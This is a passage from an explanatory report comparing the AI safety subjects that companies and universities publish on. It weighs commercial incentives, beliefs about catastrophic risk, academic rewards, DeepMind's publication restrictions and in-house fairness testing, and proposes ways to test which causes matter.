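| Usefulness | Chatbots understand requests better, and the benefit comes quickly | Agents that cooperate well will be more valuable as companies deploy more of them |

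RLHF benefits a company in all three ways. Debate was still too speculative to do much for a company's reputation or sales. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF. The small number of publications on debate in 2025 fits this expectation.

Multi-agent safety research addresses problems such as a collision between two self-driving cars from different manufacturers, each of which expected the other to give way. Each car might have passed its own manufacturer's tests. To prevent such accidents, the manufacturers may have to test their systems together, but neither gains much by starting first, and joint testing could expose trade secrets or raise antitrust concerns.

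Delaney and colleagues did not expect these incentives to become much stronger, so they thought multi-agent safety might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. They thought the same of safety by design and of model organisms, deliberately flawed models that researchers build to study a dangerous trait. But they noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that funds multi-agent research. Company leaders may be more interested in multi-agent safety than their companies' papers suggest.

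Companies have mixed incentives to research interpretability. Most customers will never notice the research, though it may attract talented engineers. A better understanding of models could lead to better products, but only indirectly. If governments are going to require companies to explain their models' decisions, a company that can already do so will have an advantage. But a company might also worry that progress in interpretability will encourage governments to introduce such rules.

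The same problem arises with model organisms. A company that has demonstrated a danger in its own lab may find it harder to defend against a negligence claim, so it has a reason not to look for dangers. An explanation that can account for both a lot of research and very little is hard to test. Delaney and colleagues also published their incentives analysis together with the paper counts, so the fit between the two is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about later years would be.

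Companies also have incentives to work on fairness and privacy. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad publicity. One, from a large manufacturer, said it was easy to get support for privacy assessments and bias tests because people already knew about these problems, but harder to make the case for considering effects on workers' jobs.

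Companies' commercial incentives are consistent with the publication record on privacy. Strauss and colleagues attribute Google's prominence in privacy and security research to its commercial interest in offering secure cloud services. On fairness, the leading AI companies have recently published less research than their incentives would seem to predict, though they may be keeping much of the work internal.

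### Beliefs about catastrophic risk

Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' choice of subjects to commercial incentives and to what they call "x-risk" ideology. Existential risks, or x-risks, threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. They argue that alignment and evaluation research grew out of a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic events and treats the model itself as the source of danger. A researcher who thinks this way will want to examine a model before its release, and may be less interested in how a hospital uses it afterwards. Strauss and colleagues point out that some of OpenAI's early papers drew lessons from systems in use, and say the company later shifted its focus toward existential risks and profitable applications.

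"Ideology" may be the wrong word for these choices, because it suggests that they rest on something other than evidence. Founders and staff may simply think that these risks are the most serious. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Someone who believes that a future model could help terrorists start a pandemic has an obvious reason to work on that before biased hiring tools. They may be wrong about the danger, but people who think so disagree with them about the size of the risk.

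Interviews support the view that beliefs differ between the sectors. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves. All the participants from frontier companies said their colleagues regularly talked about this. One said that company leaders encouraged such conversations, whereas academics feared losing funding over them. Academic participants described a sceptical culture, shaped by decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and by peer review that rewards criticism.

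It is harder to show that these beliefs determine what people study. Someone already worried about catastrophic risk may apply to Anthropic for that reason, and someone who joins for the salary may come to share the worry.

Strauss and colleagues also think that the same ideas spread to universities through Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They do not measure this influence. If they are right, beliefs explain less of the difference between the sectors, because people who hold the same beliefs should choose similar subjects wherever they work. Beliefs might then explain why one group at Berkeley studies the same problems as Anthropic while another group at Berkeley studies fairness.

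Beliefs and profits both favour RLHF, so research on it reveals little about which matters more. Subjects that matter for catastrophic risk but are unlikely to earn money soon are a better test. Three of these, model organisms, power-seeking and safety by design, account for only six of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. Concern about catastrophe seems to have produced few papers where there was little commercial benefit. Anthropic's interpretability research is the best evidence to the contrary, because the company published more on the subject than its two rivals even though the commercial benefits were uncertain.

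### Academic rewards, conferences and funders

Academics build careers on papers, so they have reason to choose subjects in which a small team can produce a clear result, such as a proof that a training method protects privacy, a new measure of fairness, or a criticism of a system already in use. Interpretability research can also produce such results, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so academic rewards do little to explain why companies would lead on it.

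Universities and companies can approach the same problem differently, as they do with the security of AI agents, which can take actions such as running code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares academic research with 21 agent systems in production. Sixteen of these systems let people configure what an agent may do, 15 ask for approval while the agent is working, and 14 let people specify policies for it. Academics, by contrast, have mostly tried to automate protection fully. Some have designed formal languages for writing security policies, which offer strong theoretical guarantees but are too difficult for ordinary developers.

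Academics may favour automation partly because a theorem about a policy language is probably easier to publish than a better permission screen, though the comparison doesn't test this. They may also expect people to approve permission requests without reading them.

Conferences could affect the choice of subject too. Fairness researchers have FAccT and AIES, while safety researchers have no equivalent. Hagendorff and Meding studied three machine learning conferences and found no significant difference in how often academic and company papers used terms about social impact. Ahmed and colleagues, who included journals and many other conferences, found that universities gave more attention to responsible AI. Some of the difference between the sectors may therefore come from where people publish. But the two studies also cover different years and used different methods, which could explain why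 their results differ.

The evidence on funders consists mostly of single cases. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into research on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, a subject the three companies had published almost nothing about. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a nonprofit describes paying for student fellowships at universities. The manager thinks research involving human participants belongs at universities because they provide ethical oversight and are more neutral. Companies can also influence what outsiders study. More than a thousand teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new unlearning methods.

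These cases show where money and attention went, but not what the researchers would have studied otherwise. A researcher who wins a grant for mathematical guarantees has probably worked on them before.

The job market may lead universities and companies to study more similar subjects. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry. A student who hopes to work at Anthropic has a good reason to write a thesis on interpretability, even if her department has no particular interest in it.

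### Work that companies do not publish

A company's papers can give a misleading picture of its research if it publishes some subjects more readily than others. In this invented example, a company divides its projects equally between four subjects:

| Subject | Projects | Papers | Share of projects | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 25 | 20 | 25% | 50% |
| RLHF | 25 | 10 | 25% | 25% |
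| Robustness | 25 | 5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Fairness | 25 | 5 | 25% | 12.5% |

The company appears to specialise in interpretability, although it has no preference for it at all.

Delaney and colleagues give reasons to expect companies and universities to publish on different subjects. Interpretability research is less risky for companies to publish than their defences against hostile prompts. Publishing research that makes a model both safer and more capable may help competitors, and publishing some findings could affect national security. Researchers also sometimes don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

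#### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to let its teams keep contributing to the wider research community.

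The rules reportedly made it especially hard to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or weaknesses in products. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers said the company held back studies in which Google's models performed worse and studies of weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Finding weaknesses is a large part of robustness research and safety evaluation, so rules like these would probably affect those subjects more than most interpretability research. It is unclear how many safety papers DeepMind has delayed or stopped.

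#### Fairness work inside companies

Companies may also keep quiet about fairness. Wang and colleagues interviewed someone at a social media company that was trying to make its AI more responsible but was afraid to say so, because journalists might criticise the attempt. Another interviewee worried about lawsuits. A company that studies bias in its own product creates internal documents that could embarrass it, and a plaintiff can demand them during discovery, a stage that even a weak case can reach.

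*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what companies do in private. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, that used interviews, surveys or other methods to study people who work on AI in industry.

In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Others had, often on their own initiative or after a public complaint, and some discovered biases by accident. Studies published after 2023 describe established in-house procedures much more often. Some teams now look for bias in the training data while they are still deciding what the system should do. Work on explainability and documentation also became more routine, and for some employees good documentation is now a performance target. Four surveys asked practitioners to rank their concerns about responsible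 AI, and privacy came first in all of them.

In-house fairness testing thus seems to have become more common while bias research probably shrank as a share of leading AI companies' safety papers. Some of the work may have moved from research teams to product teams. However, the two findings cover different groups of companies. The review includes banks, healthcare firms and startups, while the dataset that shows the decline covers five leading AI developers.

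Most of the studies in the review also rely on what employees told researchers. Researchers observed people at work in only three of them, using a method called contextual inquiry. The later studies usually involved different people from the earlier ones, so some of the apparent progress could be due to differences in who took part. One exception is a study by Vaast, based on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too thought AI ethics had become more important, which makes the general trend more credible.

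Companies can do more fairness testing without doing more fairness research. An engineer who runs a free toolkit on a hiring model may prevent real harm but discover nothing new. The work can also be superficial. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and practitioners often complain of too little time and too few staff. Some fear that their checks will become a formality. The review describes these problems at length, although five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research and might be inclined to see progress.

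Company work can be counted as academic research. About 87% of the 161 studies have an academic author, while about 20% have an industry author. If a university team interviews a company's engineers about how they test for bias, the paper counts as academic research on fairness, even though the company ran the tests. Strauss and colleagues also did not count system cards, where a company may report its tests for bias.

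A company that publishes few papers on a subject may still do a lot of work on it, but outsiders cannot check or build on work they never see. A nonprofit policy manager in *Studying People to Study AI* complained that much of the evidence about models comes from companies with a business interest in making those models look robust.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

Researchers who move from a university to a company could help show which explanations matter most. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) suggests comparing the content of their papers before and after the move with that of similar researchers who stayed in academia. For a single subject, the comparison would be

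effect of moving = change in movers' topic share − change in stayers' topic share

Suppose the share of papers about fairness falls from 30% to 10% among researchers who move from universities to companies, and from 30% to 25% among those who stay. The share falls by 15 percentage points more among those who move, and the move may explain that difference. If they had instead kept their old subjects, the sectors would differ mainly because companies hire people who already work on certain subjects.

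Comparing researchers who move with those who stay works only if the two groups are similar. According to Färber and Tampakis, the same study found that deep learning researchers and highly cited researchers were more likely to switch. Some people also move because they want to change subject. One way to reduce this problem is to compare people who have already moved with people who will move a year or two later, since both groups wanted to leave.

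Moves from companies to universities would test whether researchers need access to a company's models. If interpretability researchers return to a university and continue the same work, they evidently did not need it. Moves between companies could help isolate the effects of a company's rules and values, because the researchers keep their access to large models. There are enough such moves to study. Of the research and engineering staff who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki. If former DeepMind researchers start publishing on model weaknesses soon after arriving at Anthropic, they may have done similar work at DeepMind but been unable to publish it.

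Changes in access to models offer another way to test whether lack of access limits academic research. When a company releases the weights of a powerful model, academics can examine its internal workings as well as its outputs. If lack of access was limiting them, their research on the internals of large models should then grow faster than their research on subjects that require only outputs, such as jailbreaks. Comparing the two helps rule out a general rise in interest in AI as the cause. Companies could run a similar test by sharing usage records with some universities before others.

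To test whether beliefs affect the choice of subject, researchers could ask people in both sectors how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and then compare their papers. If beliefs matter more than employers, academics who worry about a catastrophe should choose subjects closer to those of worried company researchers than to those of unworried academics.

DeepMind's publication rules could show how much selective publication matters. An embargo alone would delay papers by six months, after which they should appear at about the old rate. If papers on product weaknesses remained rare while the company's other papers recovered, the tougher review would be a more likely cause than the embargo. DeepMind's researchers might also have lost interest in the subject, but job advertisements and the size of its security teams could help rule that out.
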